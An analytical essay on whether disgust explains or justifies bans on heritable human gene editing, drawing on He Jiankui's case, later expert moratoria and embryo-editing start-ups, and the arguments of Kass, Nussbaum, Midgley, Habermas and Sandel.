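Someone who thinks disgust explains the refusal can accept all this and reply that disgust matters only when benefits are modest. Suppose a government permits a technology when its benefits outweigh its risks and the public's revulsion combined. IVF passes this test because its benefits are large. A technology whose benefits only slightly exceed its risks could fail because of revulsion.

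People would probably still reject germline editing now even if nobody felt revulsion, because its risks exceed its benefits for almost every couple. Disgust would matter only if editing became safe enough for the benefits to exceed the risks, which recent gains in accuracy have made easier to imagine. Small benefits may therefore explain the refusal now, and disgust may explain a later one. However, this account makes disgust much weaker than a taboo, which would stop people from weighing risks and benefits at all.

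Disgust might also keep the benefits small. If politicians and investors avoid a field because it repels them or their voters, scientists have less money to improve the technique, and its poor results then seem to justify the ban. American researchers cannot use public money to edit embryos, and a company that paid for the work itself could not test it in patients. If the gains are decades away, as the sceptic says to explain the refusal, the refusal may itself have caused part of the delay.

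More research could increase the benefits. The National Academies think that very safe and efficient editing might provide more usable embryos for couples who now have only one or two. That could make editing worthwhile for many of the million couples who rely on testing. However, the American funding ban is about destroying embryos, so it would apply even if nobody were worried about eugenics. More money also wouldn't change the odds for a couple with five embryos and one dominant disease gene, who already have a 31 in 32 chance that at least one embryo is free of the disease.

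## How the prohibition has fared since the first edited babies

He Jiankui broke the prohibition to create the first gene-edited babies, but their parents had almost nothing to gain from editing because they could have had healthy children without it. In both families the father had HIV and the mother did not. Wang and Yang (2019) point out in *Gene-edited babies* that fertility clinics could already help such men have uninfected children, with a very high success rate.

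*The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019) describes a meeting in June 2017 between He Jiankui, then a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, and two couples with fertility problems who were considering taking part in his embryo-editing experiment. "We want to tell you some serious things that might be scary," he told them.

### What the experiment did

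He Jiankui's team wanted to make the children themselves resistant to HIV. The virus gets into white blood cells with the help of a surface protein made from a gene called CCR5. Some Europeans inherit a version of the gene, CCR5Δ32, that slows the disease or protects them from many strains. The team cut the gene with CRISPR-Cas9 without trying to copy this version, and let the cells rejoin the ends, which often adds or removes a few DNA letters at random.

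According to the data he presented, one of the twins, known as Lulu, had one normal copy of the gene and one missing 15 letters. Both of her sister Nana's copies were altered. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so losing 15 leaves the rest of the gene readable, and Lulu's altered copy may produce a slightly shorter protein with unknown effects. Wang and Yang add that Europeans' experience with CCR5Δ32 was a poor guide, because researchers had never identified a Chinese person with two copies of it. Mice without a working CCR5 gene are also more vulnerable to various viral infections.

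The safety tests were inadequate. To look for off-target edits, the team grew only one line of stem cells from one edited embryo. Such lines pick up mutations as they grow, so the researchers would have needed several lines from both edited and unedited embryos to tell which changes the editing had caused. Of the 19 edited embryos they sampled, 12 still had unedited copies of the gene, and the samples could not rule out mosaicism. He Jiankui promised to monitor the children's health for years but did not say who would pay for this or take responsibility if they fell ill.

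### Why scientists condemned him

He Jiankui announced the births on 25 November 2018 and presented his data three days later at the summit in Hong Kong. By then more than 100 Chinese scientists and scholars had signed a statement that denounced the trial and mentioned doubts about CRISPR's accuracy and off-target effects. In *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy*, Caplan (2019) describes "a torrent of almost universal criticism" on scientific and ethical grounds, and objects to presenting the work through a press conference and YouTube.

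Critics said that the procedure was dangerous and unnecessary, and that He Jiankui had worked in secret and broken the rules. Most of these objections would apply to any reckless medical experiment. Wang and Yang, who edit genes in China, say they were "shocked" and "enraged", which suggests anger more than disgust. They also recommend more laboratory research on editing embryos, sperm and eggs, because better techniques may one day provide solutions for genetic diseases. They probably wouldn't want to improve heritable editing if they found it revolting.

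Some of the language was closer to disgust. The Star's *Genes, power and controversy* (2026) reports that people reviled him as "China's Dr Frankenstein", a name that suggests he was repellent as well as dangerous. But gene-editing scientists also had a professional reason to distance themselves from him, so their statements may not reveal everything they felt.

### Prison and afterwards

A court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui on 30 December 2019, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Of the two embryologists who had worked with him, Zhang Renli and Qin Jinzhou, one got two years and the other got a suspended sentence of 18 months. All three pleaded guilty, according to *Human genome editing*, an article on how to prevent rogue experiments. The charge was practising medicine without a qualification, so a licensed doctor who made the same edits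 before China changed the law in 2021 might have escaped it.

His university had already dismissed him in January 2019. He left prison in April 2022 and announced a new laboratory that November, according to Fortune (2023). In a February 2023 interview he said, "I did it too quickly."

Three years later, in January 2026, he was less apologetic, telling the New York Times that people had not been ready for his work. Vesti.bg's *Китайският д-р Франкенщайн*, a Bulgarian report of the interview, says an unnamed sponsor provides him with a spacious flat and a bodyguard, and a state-funded medical academy in Shenzhen had recently offered him a post. He said he was looking for ways to prevent Alzheimer's disease and Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and experimenting only on mice. The authorities have taken his passport but let him speak freely. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona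 State University and has known him for years, thinks China now regards him as a potential asset.

He Jiankui himself has a limit. Anyone who used editing to raise IQ, he said, should go to prison.

### Whether the taint spread

If people felt disgust at the experiment, the taint should have spread to people and work connected with it, as it spread from the murderer to his sweater. The punishment of Zhang and Qin is not evidence that it spread, because they took part in the experiment.

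Cathy Tie, the chief executive of Origin Genomics, is a better case. She married He Jiankui after his release from prison, and they have since separated. NPR reports that her work attracts extra scrutiny because of the relationship, although she says he has no role in her company. The scrutiny could be contagion, but an investor might also reasonably wonder whether she shares his judgement about risk.

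The stigma did not spread to somatic editing, which uses the same tools. The United States approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease in 2023, five years after the scandal. Hunt reports that doctors in Britain used base editing in 2022 to treat a teenager with leukaemia, and that eight more children and two adults have since had the treatment. Embryo editing research also continued, and a leading journal published the results. If CRISPR itself had disgusted people, they would probably have been more reluctant to use it on sick children.

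Scientists stayed away from heritable editing. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* quotes Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who spent years editing embryos in Oregon, as saying that he saw no sign of anyone wanting to take the technique into clinics until several companies appeared in 2025. Many scientists had the skill. In the Financial Times' *Jailed for gene-editing, a notorious scientist is not done yet* (2026), Henry Greely, a law professor at Stanford, says that hundreds or even thousands could have done the experiment "if they had the money and stupidity". The prospect of prison or of harming a child, rather than disgust, may have restrained them.

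Some people who remain interested in the field are discreet about it. In June 2025 about 100 people met in Berkeley, California, for a conference on embryo editing and embryo selection. The organisers asked them not to reveal who had spoken or attended, and one participant later posted a photograph with two people's faces blacked out. Many conferences have a similar rule about names, but the blacked-out faces suggest that, like the students who hid a Nazi armband under a jacket, people feared for their reputations, since anyone who felt contaminated by the subject would have stayed at home.

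### Evans's barrier on the slope

John Evans, who co-directs the Institute for Practical Ethics at the University of California, San Diego, argues that the prohibition had lost its foundation before most people noticed. In a post for OUPblog (2020), he describes the ethics of gene editing as a slippery slope that runs from somatic editing to cure disease, which everyone accepts, down to a society that designs people for particular purposes, as in the novel *Brave New World*. Each step makes the next more likely because people get used to it.

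People can accept a first step if a barrier will keep later steps from going too far. Evans says the line between somatic and germline editing was that barrier for about 50 years. It reassured people that doctors could treat the sick without ending up redesigning the species.

Evans distinguishes barriers from "speed bumps", conditions that scientists can eventually meet. Safety is a speed bump, because a person whose only objection is risk has to accept designed children once the technique is safe. Parental choice is not a barrier either, because parents could choose enhancement. A rule that editing must improve health also fails as a barrier, because the World Health Organization defines health as complete physical, mental and social wellbeing, which could cover almost anything. In the disgust debate, a barrier resembles a taboo, while a speed bump is the kind of condition a prudent person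 would want.

*Setting ethical limits on human gene editing* (Evans, 2021) argues that the germline barrier has fallen. *Are we ready?* (Medical Xpress, 2021) quotes Evans's explanation: before CRISPR, "germline modification was always going to be impossible", so scientists gave up nothing by supporting the barrier. When some of them began to edit embryos, professional societies tried to protect the barrier, mostly by arguing that editing was unsafe, but a ban based on safety lasts only until the procedure becomes safe.

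Evans's main evidence from the He Jiankui affair is that the summit's leaders condemned the experiment but then proposed a path towards clinical trials. In doing so, they implicitly agreed with He Jiankui that heritable editing was acceptable in principle, provided that it was safe and protected the people involved.

Evans describes the British and American debate among scientists and bioethicists, which he thinks has the most influence on policy. The law has changed more slowly than that debate, and both countries still forbid pregnancies with edited embryos. But society could also reach the bottom of Evans's slippery slope without crossing the germline barrier. Parents in the United States can already pay companies to select embryos for intelligence, which requires no editing.

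### From "never" to "not yet"

Expert statements mostly support Evans, although few included an explicit "never". Hildt (2016), in *Human Germline Interventions*, describes a broad consensus, at least in Western countries, for banning heritable changes, and cites the Oviedo Convention. That treaty's ban has no clause that would lift it once editing became safe.

The organisers of the first international summit, in December 2015, had already taken a more conditional position. They called it "irresponsible" to create genetically modified children without knowing that the procedure was safe, according to MIT Technology Review's *CRISPR experts are calling for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019). They also supported laboratory research that did not lead to a pregnancy.

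*The trust game* identifies a further change in 2017, when the US academies moved from forbidding germline editing until the risks were clear to allowing it if researchers could assess the risks more reliably. The two positions have the same practical effect while the risks remain unclear. But under the newer one, supporters of editing no longer have to justify lifting a ban, and once they have met the criteria, opponents have to find another reason to refuse. The article concludes that the ethical reasoning had changed at least a year before He Jiankui's announcement. He Jiankui published five ethical principles of his own a few days before introducing the twins.

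In March 2019 a group that included Emmanuelle Charpentier, who shared a Nobel Prize for developing CRISPR, called for a moratorium on heritable editing. Genetic Literacy Project (2019) reports that the group thought five years "might be appropriate". After that, a country could go ahead if it announced its plans, consulted other countries and established that its own society broadly agreed. The group supported germline research in the laboratory, so its moratorium was a way to organise a decision it expected to face later.

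In September 2020, the National Academies' report set out a pathway to limited approval. Project Syndicate's *Heritable Human Genome Editing Is Not Inevitable* complained that the old consensus, which it thought was probably right, had collapsed and that scientists and bioethicists were now mainly planning how to proceed. The organisers of the third summit, held in London in 2023, still opposed clinical use because nobody had established that it was safe and effective and because the public debate was unfinished.

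This change fits Evans's point about impossibility. People began to weigh the benefits of editing embryos when they realised that someone might soon be able to do it, even badly. Falling error rates cannot explain the change, because experts had already been softening their language for several years when a 2020 study, described in Undark, found signs of off-target edits in nearly nine in ten cells.

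### The call for ten more years

In May 2025 three organisations that represent scientists and companies in gene and cell therapy asked for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing, twice as long as the 2019 group had suggested. They were the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT), the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine. Their reasons were that heritable editing has not been shown to be safe, that it has few uses now that other therapies are improving, and that there is no worldwide agreement on its ethics (ISCT, 2025).

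The first two reasons match the sceptic's almost word for word. But Fierce Biotech's *Gene editing leaders call for 10-year suspension of heritable human genome editing* quotes passages of the declaration that differ from the sceptic's argument. The signatories warn of "the programmed enhancement of offspring for a privileged few", which they call eugenics, and argue that even severe medical need would not excuse proponents from considering dignity and fairness.

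The organisations also proposed measures to deter heritable editing: stronger treaties and national laws, no patents on the technology, and no funding or academic rewards for researchers who went ahead. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) also proposes restricting access to the necessary equipment and materials. The declaration has no legal force, but it is a detailed plan for imposing stigma, and it depends on journals, funders and suppliers cooperating.

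After news reports about companies that wanted to edit embryos, the three organisations repeated their position more harshly. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* calls heritable editing "ethically indefensible" and asks regulators, funders and journals to "deny legitimacy and recognition" to anyone pursuing it outside the established rules. It adds that ethical concerns would remain even if researchers had safety data from several generations of monkeys and apes. This is close to a barrier in Evans's sense, but the statement also sets three speed bumps: heritable editing must remain off limits "until" there is robust governance, a compelling medical reason and proof of safety over generations.

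So one group of experts has become firmer in its opposition while the tools improved, as the disgust explanation predicts. But its members also have a commercial reason to want a ban. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine has more than 400 member organisations, many of which develop or support somatic therapies, and the declaration warns that premature germline editing could damage the credibility of genetic medicine as a whole. A company that treats sick adults would suffer if voters confused its work with designer babies. It could support a ban to avoid that association, or to hold back competitors, even if its leaders felt no disgust at germline editing.

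### The companies

Three American start-ups had plans for heritable editing by 2025. Preventive, in San Francisco, says it is studying whether the newest editing tools can safely correct serious genetic conditions in future children. Its backers include Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. He cited favourable opinion polls when he announced his interest in the field. The Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI was also a backer and that the company had raised $30 million. Those details come third-hand, from a New York Post summary quoted in *Designer babies coming?*, an otherwise unreliable blog post in which Rappoport doubts that genes exist.

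Preventive's advisers include a co-inventor of prime editing, a technique that can rewrite short stretches of DNA without cutting both strands, and Paula Amato, a fertility specialist at Oregon Health & Science University. The company has reportedly considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates, whose ban has an exception for treatment.

Bootstrap Bio's pitch centred on intelligence. On its website, the company asks why only the smart should have "access to smart genes" and promises to make genetic technology as ordinary as glasses. One of its founders suggested that the company might test gene editing on adults in Próspera, a zone in Honduras with loose rules on clinical studies.

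Manhattan Genomics, which Tie co-founded in August 2025, called its embryo-editing work the "Manhattan Project", after the programme that built the atomic bomb. Undark dates the company's closure to March 2026, while Dir.bg's *Бившата жена на създателя на първите ГМО бебета започва бизнес* says it lasted only four months. Tie attributed the closure to "co-founder conflict", and there is no sign that public revulsion drove away investors.

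Some of the technology's promoters openly say that it is not mainly for preventing disease. At the Berkeley meeting, Max Berry, a biologist and co-founder of a company called Nucleostream, showed a slide stating that germline modification "is Only for Enhancement". He thinks embryo testing leaves little disease for editing to prevent, so demand must come from parents who want smarter or taller children. The meeting's convenor, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, is also motivated by fear of AI, which he thinks is likely to destroy the world. He hopes that a more intelligent generation would have a better chance of preventing this. He therefore wants to end the taboo that the Forum commenter, who feared AI as much as he does, hoped to copy.

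### Origin Genomics

Tie launched Origin Genomics in March 2026. When NPR visited its New York laboratory that September, the company was extracting stem cells from donated embryos and using them to test which editing tools might correct inherited mutations. The company asked the reporters not to publish the laboratory's exact address, for security reasons.

Two of the donors, Nicole and Asaf Ezra, have also invested in the company. Nicole has a condition that causes growths in the bowel, which can turn into cancer, and surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was 13. The couple's odds of getting a healthy embryo are reasonable on paper, but several rounds of IVF produced only one without the mutation, and she lost that pregnancy. They have no healthy embryos left, so they might want to repair some of the affected ones.

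Tie says she has no interest in enhancement. According to TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie*, she calls embryo editing a "moral imperative" in a journal article and asks for public money. Her critics object to the company for different reasons. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, worries that it gives people false hope and that a hasty mistake would set back the whole field. Fyodor Urnov of the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that such companies are honest about their aims and thinks their real business is improving babies. Katie Hasson of the Center for Genetics and Society comes nearest to expressing revulsion. She calls some investors' vision of "mass-produced, genetically engineered humans" horrifying, but she is talking about the bottom of Evans's slope, not about sparing the Ezras' children from cancer.

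### What better editing changed

The base editors in the 2026 studies did less damage to chromosomes than CRISPR-Cas9 had, but they still left many copies of their targets unedited. In Bower and colleagues' study, the edit was incomplete or absent in 29 of the 46 samples (63 per cent). Unedited copies also remained in 12 of the 19 embryos that He Jiankui's team tested (63 per cent). The figures are not strictly comparable, because one counts samples and the other counts embryos, and the two teams edited different genes in different ways.

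Prime editing may eventually do better. In one study of ordinary body cells, researchers reduced unintended insertions and deletions to fewer than one in 500 edits, though embryos could respond differently.

Like Amander Clark, other scientists have become more hopeful as the tools have improved. Lovell-Badge, who helped to organise all three summits, says that the technology is "definitely getting there". Amato said in June 2025 that it was three to five years from being ready for clinical use, although the organisations that called for the moratorium think the necessary research would take much more than a decade. Even Dieter Egli, who considers clinical use unsafe, told Hunt that people can now discuss the pros and cons of going further.

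Very few of them want to start a pregnancy now. The prudence explanation also predicts this, because the remaining errors could still ruin a child's life. Laurie Zoloth worries about designer babies, but she thinks safety alone justifies the ban for now. She also points out that nobody can test an edited pregnancy without creating a child. That will remain true however well the laboratory studies go. Greely mentions early trials of other treatments in which people died even though nothing beforehand had suggested danger.

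In June 2025, a year before the NANOG study appeared, Armstrong announced his interest in investing in heritable editing. He and other investors may have heard of promising results early, as Mikhalchenko suspects, or they may have been willing to gamble without them. Any stigma from the He Jiankui affair did not stop them from funding the work. But the Broad Institute, which licenses base and prime editing, forbids its licensees to use them to modify the human germline.

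Legislators have changed the least. China responded to the scandal by making its law stricter. More recent Chinese rules on new biomedical technologies prohibit changes to DNA in human reproductive cells but leave some room for research, according to Holod's *Китайский «доктор Франкенштейн» назвал лидера в области генной инженерии* (2026). He Jiankui takes these rules as a sign that China is opening up, though he has an obvious interest in thinking so. In the United States, Congress has kept renewing the budget clause that stops regulators from considering edited embryos. Hurlbut credits the clause with having "held a line".

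The clause's renewal is weak evidence of disgust, even though disgust would produce a similarly firm refusal. The clause is only about 100 words long, and members of Congress can renew it within a huge spending bill without thinking about embryos at all. They also have no application backed by good safety data to refuse. Manhattan Genomics said before it closed that it was lobbying to have the clause revised. Tie now hopes to collect enough data to persuade Congress to lift it, which can work only if the members' real objection is to the errors.

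## Whether revulsion is a good reason to prohibit

A member of Congress who wanted to refuse to allow even a safe procedure could use an argument from Leon Kass, a physician and biochemist who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics. Kass thinks revulsion sometimes lets people recognise a wrong before they can explain why it is wrong. A law based on disgust may be wise if he is right, but it may be no better than a prejudice if he is mistaken.

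### Kass's argument

Kass first objected to genetic engineering on grounds that someone could accept without feeling any disgust. In a 1971 essay in *Science*, he warned that people would be more likely to engineer future generations for eugenic purposes than for therapy, and he urged "caution, restraint, delay, abstention" (*Take No for an Answer on Genetic Engineering*, The New Atlantis, 2023). His reason was that people who lack the wisdom to act well should not act. Woodcock (2001), in *The New Biology*, lists the essay's other concerns: who would distribute the benefits, how power over nature becomes power over other people, and whether people might willingly degrade themselves, for instance by pursuing the "optimum baby".

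He turned to revulsion in 1997, after the news of Dolly, the cloned sheep. Kass (1998), in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, an expanded version of a magazine article from the year before, argues for a ban on human cloning in roughly four steps:

1. Some acts are wrong even though nobody can fully explain why.
2. Revulsion can reveal such wrongs, so widespread revulsion at an act is evidence against it.
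3. Human cloning revolts most people, and not merely because it is new.
4. Those who want to go ahead must therefore prove their case, especially if nobody could undo the results.

Kass concedes that revulsion "is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. He still treats revulsion as prima facie evidence, which counts until someone rebuts it.

He was also much less worried about editing than about cloning. In the same article he had no objection in principle to treating a genetic disease in an embryo before implantation, and he called germline therapy "less radical than cloning" because it at least aims at health. An edit made that early would usually pass to descendants, so he was willing to accept what most of the bans forbid. The New Atlantis nevertheless counts him among those who have long wanted to prohibit all heritable modification.

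### Wrongs that nobody can explain

Kass lists incest between father and daughter, sex with animals, mutilating a corpse, cannibalism, rape and murder as examples of wrongs that no argument can fully explain. But the terrible harm to the victim is enough to explain why rape and murder are wrong, even if that explanation may be less vivid than the horror people feel. A father has so much power over his daughter that her consent would be doubtful, and someone who mutilates a corpse hurts the relatives and ignores what the dead person would have wanted. The hardest case to explain is probably eating a person who had agreed to it. Many people feel certain that this is wrong and cannot say why, but the case supports Kass only if we already trust that feeling.

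A defender of Kass could reply that explanations have to stop somewhere. Someone who says that murder is wrong because it destroys a life may struggle to say why destroying a life is wrong. Econlib (2009) discusses Kass from the standpoint of ethical intuitionism, the view that people can know some moral truths without deriving them from others. But an intuition need not involve disgust. Most people are sure it is wrong to break a promise to a dying friend, though the thought doesn't disgust them. So even if some moral knowledge needs no argument, Kass still has to show that revulsion is a source of it.

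### Whether revulsion detects wrongs

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks disgust is a very poor guide to wrongdoing. In *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), she accepts that disgust at things like rotten food roughly tracks danger. But societies have projected it onto Jews, women, gay men and people of low caste, imagining them as slimy, smelly or diseased. She traces this to people's unease about having animal bodies that decay and die, which they relieve by treating another group as more animal than themselves. She would rather base law on anger, because an angry person claims that somebody has done harm, and others can check that claim.

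Two murder cases illustrate her worry. Kahan (1998), in *The Anatomy of Disgust*, describes how Stephen Carr shot two women he had watched making love at their campsite, killing one. He said the sight had overwhelmed him with revulsion, but the judge refused to hear psychiatric evidence about it, and the court convicted him of first-degree murder. Richard Bernardski shot and killed two gay men. His judge shared his distaste, turned down the prosecution's request for life imprisonment and gave him a sentence more typical of manslaughter. Both killers may have felt real disgust, but that disgust was not evidence that their victims had done anything wrong.

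Daniel Kelly, another philosopher, attributes such mistakes to the way disgust evolved. In *Yuck!* (2011) he argues that disgust is suited to avoiding infection. Missing a real threat could kill, while avoiding safe food meant only a lost meal, so natural selection favoured a reaction with a "hair trigger" and many false alarms. Clark and Fessler (2015), in *The Role of Disgust in Norms, and of Norms in Disgust Research*, note that Kelly would not use disgust even for good causes, because he thinks people slide too easily from condemning someone to dehumanising them. They also cite the psychologist Paul Bloom, who compares moral judgments based on disgust to a coin toss. If Bloom is right, revulsion is no evidence that an act is wrong, since people would feel it as often at harmless acts as at wrong ones.

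Adams (2020), in *Moral Decisions about Human Germ-line Modification*, extends the doubt to evolved moral reactions in general. Humans also evolved urges to cheat and dominate, so a reaction is not good simply because it is innate, and one that helped hunter-gatherers may not suit a world with nuclear weapons. Adams adds that germline editing poses its own problem because it might eventually change people's moral reactions. If parents edited their descendants to feel less revulsion, the descendants' approval would not show that the editing was right.

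Clark and Fessler reply that the critics choose their examples selectively, since people also feel disgust at hypocrisy, betrayal and racism. Disgust once helped to sustain American laws against interracial marriage, and people now feel disgust at those laws. But defending disgust this way means giving up Kass's main claim, because we cannot use a feeling that has supported both sides of a question to decide which side was right. Clark and Fessler accept this and call disgust "norm-neutral", meaning that it shows what a person values, whether or not those values are sound.

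Kass could answer that he trusts revulsion only in "crucial cases" and only when most of humanity shares it. Widespread agreement would be better evidence than one judge's distaste. But disgust at homosexuality has also been very widespread, and Kass gives no way to identify the crucial cases beforehand.

### Whether people merely prefer what they know

Kass denies that cloning repels people only because it is strange. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to check claims of this kind in *The Reversal Test* (2006). They would ask someone who opposes making children more intelligent whether children should be slightly less intelligent. Someone who says no must think the present level is about the best possible, which would be a remarkable coincidence. A person who cannot explain why it would be best probably just favours the status quo. There can be good explanations, for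 instance that the change would be risky or that evolution has already produced a useful level.

They also imagine that a chemical in the water supply is about to cause everyone mild brain damage. Scientists offer a safe gene therapy that raises intelligence just enough to compensate, and most of us would take it. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, so everyone will become more intelligent than people were before unless somebody adds more of it to the water. Hardly anyone would want to do that, which makes it hard to argue that higher intelligence is bad in itself.

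The test works less well against people who object to the method, because someone repelled by altering embryos can consistently refuse to edit them in either direction. In Meyer and colleagues' survey, more people objected to editing than to embryo selection for the same purpose, so the method seems to matter.

A friend once put a similar challenge to Kass. Suppose humans had always reproduced asexually and somebody invented sex, promising more variety among children. Would Kass then defend asexual reproduction as natural and profound? He answered that human life could never have existed without sex, since only simple organisms reproduce asexually. That may be true, but it avoids the question of whether people used to another way of reproducing would find sex as repellent as he finds cloning.

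Revulsion can also fade with familiarity, as it apparently did with IVF. Kass thinks familiarity can corrupt, and quotes Dostoevsky's line that man gets used to everything. People can get used to wrongs, but if lasting revulsion confirms that something is wrong and fading revulsion only shows that people have stopped noticing the wrong, no change in public feeling could count against Kass's view.

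### When a poor alarm is worth heeding

Even if revulsion is often mistaken, it may be worth heeding when ignoring it could lead to an irreversible disaster. Suppose scientists invent 100 technologies, 5 of which would lead to such disasters. People feel revulsion at 4 of these 5 and at 38 of the 95 harmless ones. Their revulsion is a false alarm in 38 of 42 cases, or about nine times in ten. The table compares three policies, counting each harmless technology given up as a loss of 1. All the figures are invented.

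| Policy | Harmless technologies lost | Disasters | Total cost if a disaster costs 5 | If it costs 20 | If it costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban nothing | 0 | 5 | 25 | 100 | 500 |
| Ban what revolts people | 38 | 1 | 43 | 58 | 138 |
| Ban everything | 95 | 0 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

With these figures, following revulsion is the best of these policies only when a disaster is between 9.5 and 57 times as bad as the loss of a technology. If a disaster is 20 times as bad, for example, following revulsion is best even though it is usually wrong. At 5 times, it is better to ban nothing. At 100 times, it is better to ban everything, because revulsion misses one disaster, and that disaster would outweigh the additional technologies lost to a total ban.

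To be a good reason to prohibit, revulsion also has to distinguish dangerous technologies from harmless ones better than chance. If people felt revulsion at half of the dangerous technologies and half of the harmless ones, as Bloom's coin toss implies, either banning nothing or banning everything would always do at least as well on average as banning what revolts them.

Kass worried about irreversible changes to human nature. Early trials of editing could do lasting harm, but only to a few families, and doctors could stop if a child was hurt. Changing the species would take much wider use over generations. A mistaken ban could also do irreversible harm, since repealing it would not bring back a child who died of a disease that editing would have prevented. That harm is small now but would grow as the technique improved.

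A government can reduce the harm from false alarms by pausing a technology rather than banning it permanently. Suppose a pause does a tenth as much harm as a ban, and an inquiry always reaches the right answer. The 38 false alarms would then do as much harm as losing 3.8 useful technologies, and revulsion would be worth acting on even if a disaster were no worse than losing one. Real inquiries are sometimes wrong, so this is the most favourable case.

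### Revulsion as a reason to look harder

The British philosopher Mary Midgley wanted people to treat revulsion more or less in this way. In *Biotechnology and Monstrosity* (2000), she argues against dismissing the "yuk factor", the gut sense that some biotechnology is repugnant, as a mere feeling. It sometimes rests on legitimate objections, which people can eventually put into words, weigh, and accept or reject. She and Kass differ most when people look for reasons behind their revulsion and find none. Midgley allows that the objection may then deserve to be dismissed, while Kass is suspicious of anyone who tries to explain the horror away.

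Gonzalez-Arnal thinks even Midgley gives the feeling too much weight. Midgley connects the "yuk" feeling with the unnaturalness of chimeras, which are organisms that combine cells from different sources, such as two species. Gonzalez-Arnal argues that chimeras are not unnatural according to current evolutionary theory, and that the feeling should play no part in judging the technology. She reaches this conclusion by asking what the feeling might be a response to, which is close to the method Midgley recommends.

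The editors of The New Atlantis make the opposite complaint, that the inquiry never ends. They say democracies have already rejected germline editing, and that where it is illegal, further debate can only loosen the rules. In 2019 lobbyists for the fertility industry, which wanted to offer mitochondrial donation, nearly persuaded the US House of Representatives to drop the budget clause, but the House Appropriations Committee restored it almost unanimously. This suggests that at least some members had thought about the clause and wanted to keep it. But if a country refuses to reopen the question, it cannot find out whether its revulsion was mistaken.

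### Arguments that do not need disgust

Several objections to germline editing would make sense to someone who felt no revulsion. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas offers one in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001). A teenager can argue with her parents about piano lessons and eventually refuse to go, but she cannot argue with a choice they made about her genes before she was born. She may come to feel that she is partly someone else's project, and that she is not the equal of the people who designed her. Habermas makes an exception for preventing severe disease, because parents can reasonably assume that the child would agree.

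Critics answer that a child whose genes were left to chance has no more control over them than a designed child. Habermas replies that only the designed child's genes reflect another person's plans for the child. This is a fair objection to a couple who edit an embryo's genes because they want a violinist. It is a weaker objection to an edit that improves health or memory, since a child could use those for almost any purpose.

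Michael Sandel, a political philosopher who served on Kass's council, finds the appeal to autonomy unconvincing and objects instead to the attitude of the parents. In *The Case against Perfection* (2007) he argues that parents should accept their children as gifts rather than try to control their traits by design. He also argues that people who know their talents are largely luck have a reason to help the less fortunate, and he fears they would lose that reason if their parents had paid for those talents. He sees no conflict between accepting a child as a gift and treating a child who is sick. When critics point out that ambitious parents already hire tutors and coaches, Sandel agrees and criticises those parents too, so his objection is not specific to genetics.

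Some disabled people object that editing out a condition expresses contempt for those who live with it. Veit, Anomaly and colleagues, one of whom has type 1 diabetes, admit in *Can ‘eugenics’ be defended?* (2021) that if no new cases occurred, he would have fewer people to share the experience with and companies would have less reason to look for better treatments. They still think the disease is worth preventing. They also complain that people use the word "eugenics" in place of an argument, since by a broad definition anyone who accepts prenatal testing is a eugenicist. The label can lead people to extend their revulsion at Nazi crimes to a voluntary practice without anyone explaining what the two have in common.

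Adams shares Zoloth's worry about inequality. Making enhancement free would not fully resolve it, since people who refused enhancement might still lose out. Adams also argues that changes on this scale need the consent of the whole species, through decisions that most people in every part of the world would accept as legitimate.

Kass objects that nobody can test cloning without experimenting on a child, and Zoloth makes much the same objection to editing. Kass adds that the child could not consent. This objection applies even to treatment. But the same was true of the first IVF pregnancy, and few people now think doctors should never have attempted it.

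Habermas's and Sandel's arguments, like many of the laws, are much more effective against enhancement than against treatment. The arguments may also owe something to disgust. Kahan, in a blog post for the Cultural Cognition Project, says people of all political views see harm in whatever disgusts them. His example is a small working rifle sold for children, which disgusted him after a five-year-old boy killed his sister with one. He thinks disgust makes liberals overestimate how many lives gun restrictions would save while they ignore swimming pools, which kill more children. An opponent of editing could sincerely exaggerate its dangers in the same way. But an argument that began in disgust may still be sound, and we can find out only by examining it.

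### Revulsion as a tool

Kass treats revulsion as evidence that an act is wrong, and Midgley treats it as a prompt to inquire. Kahan defends a third use, which is to enforce a conclusion reached on other grounds. He thinks liberals should redirect disgust instead of trying to abolish it, and he describes hate-crime laws as an attempt to make bigots the object of revulsion. He warns that if liberals renounce disgust, only the defenders of brutal hierarchies will use it.

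Disgust can deter people whether or not it detects a real wrong. Clark and Fessler point out that people who show disgust let others know that they recognise and condemn the breach of a rule. Kass relies on this effect. He accepts that scientists might secretly defy a cloning ban, but he expects that never being able to take credit would deter them. But stigma deters only people who can foresee it. It did not deter He Jiankui, who announced his work on YouTube and seems to have expected admiration.

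Using disgust in this way can be manipulative because it can bypass people's judgement instead of informing it. A photograph of a smoker's diseased lung is disgusting, but it shows a real effect of smoking. Clark and Fessler also describe a campaign by the columnist Dan Savage against Senator Rick Santorum, who had mentioned homosexuality alongside bestiality. Savage held a contest to give the senator's surname an obscene meaning and got the new definition to the top of search results. Many liberals enjoyed the campaign, but it did not explain what was wrong with Santorum's views, and it would have worked equally well against a blameless man.

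An honest campaigner should therefore aim disgust at whatever makes the act wrong, and should be willing to tell the audience so. Someone who opposes germline editing only because of its errors, but shows people photographs of Nazi doctors because error rates bore them, is manipulating them. This could also backfire. If the errors disappeared, the campaigner would have no objection left, but the public might still be disgusted, and families who needed the treatment would go without it. But a campaigner who expected companies to exaggerate the safety of editing might want opposition that lasted beyond the first encouraging result.

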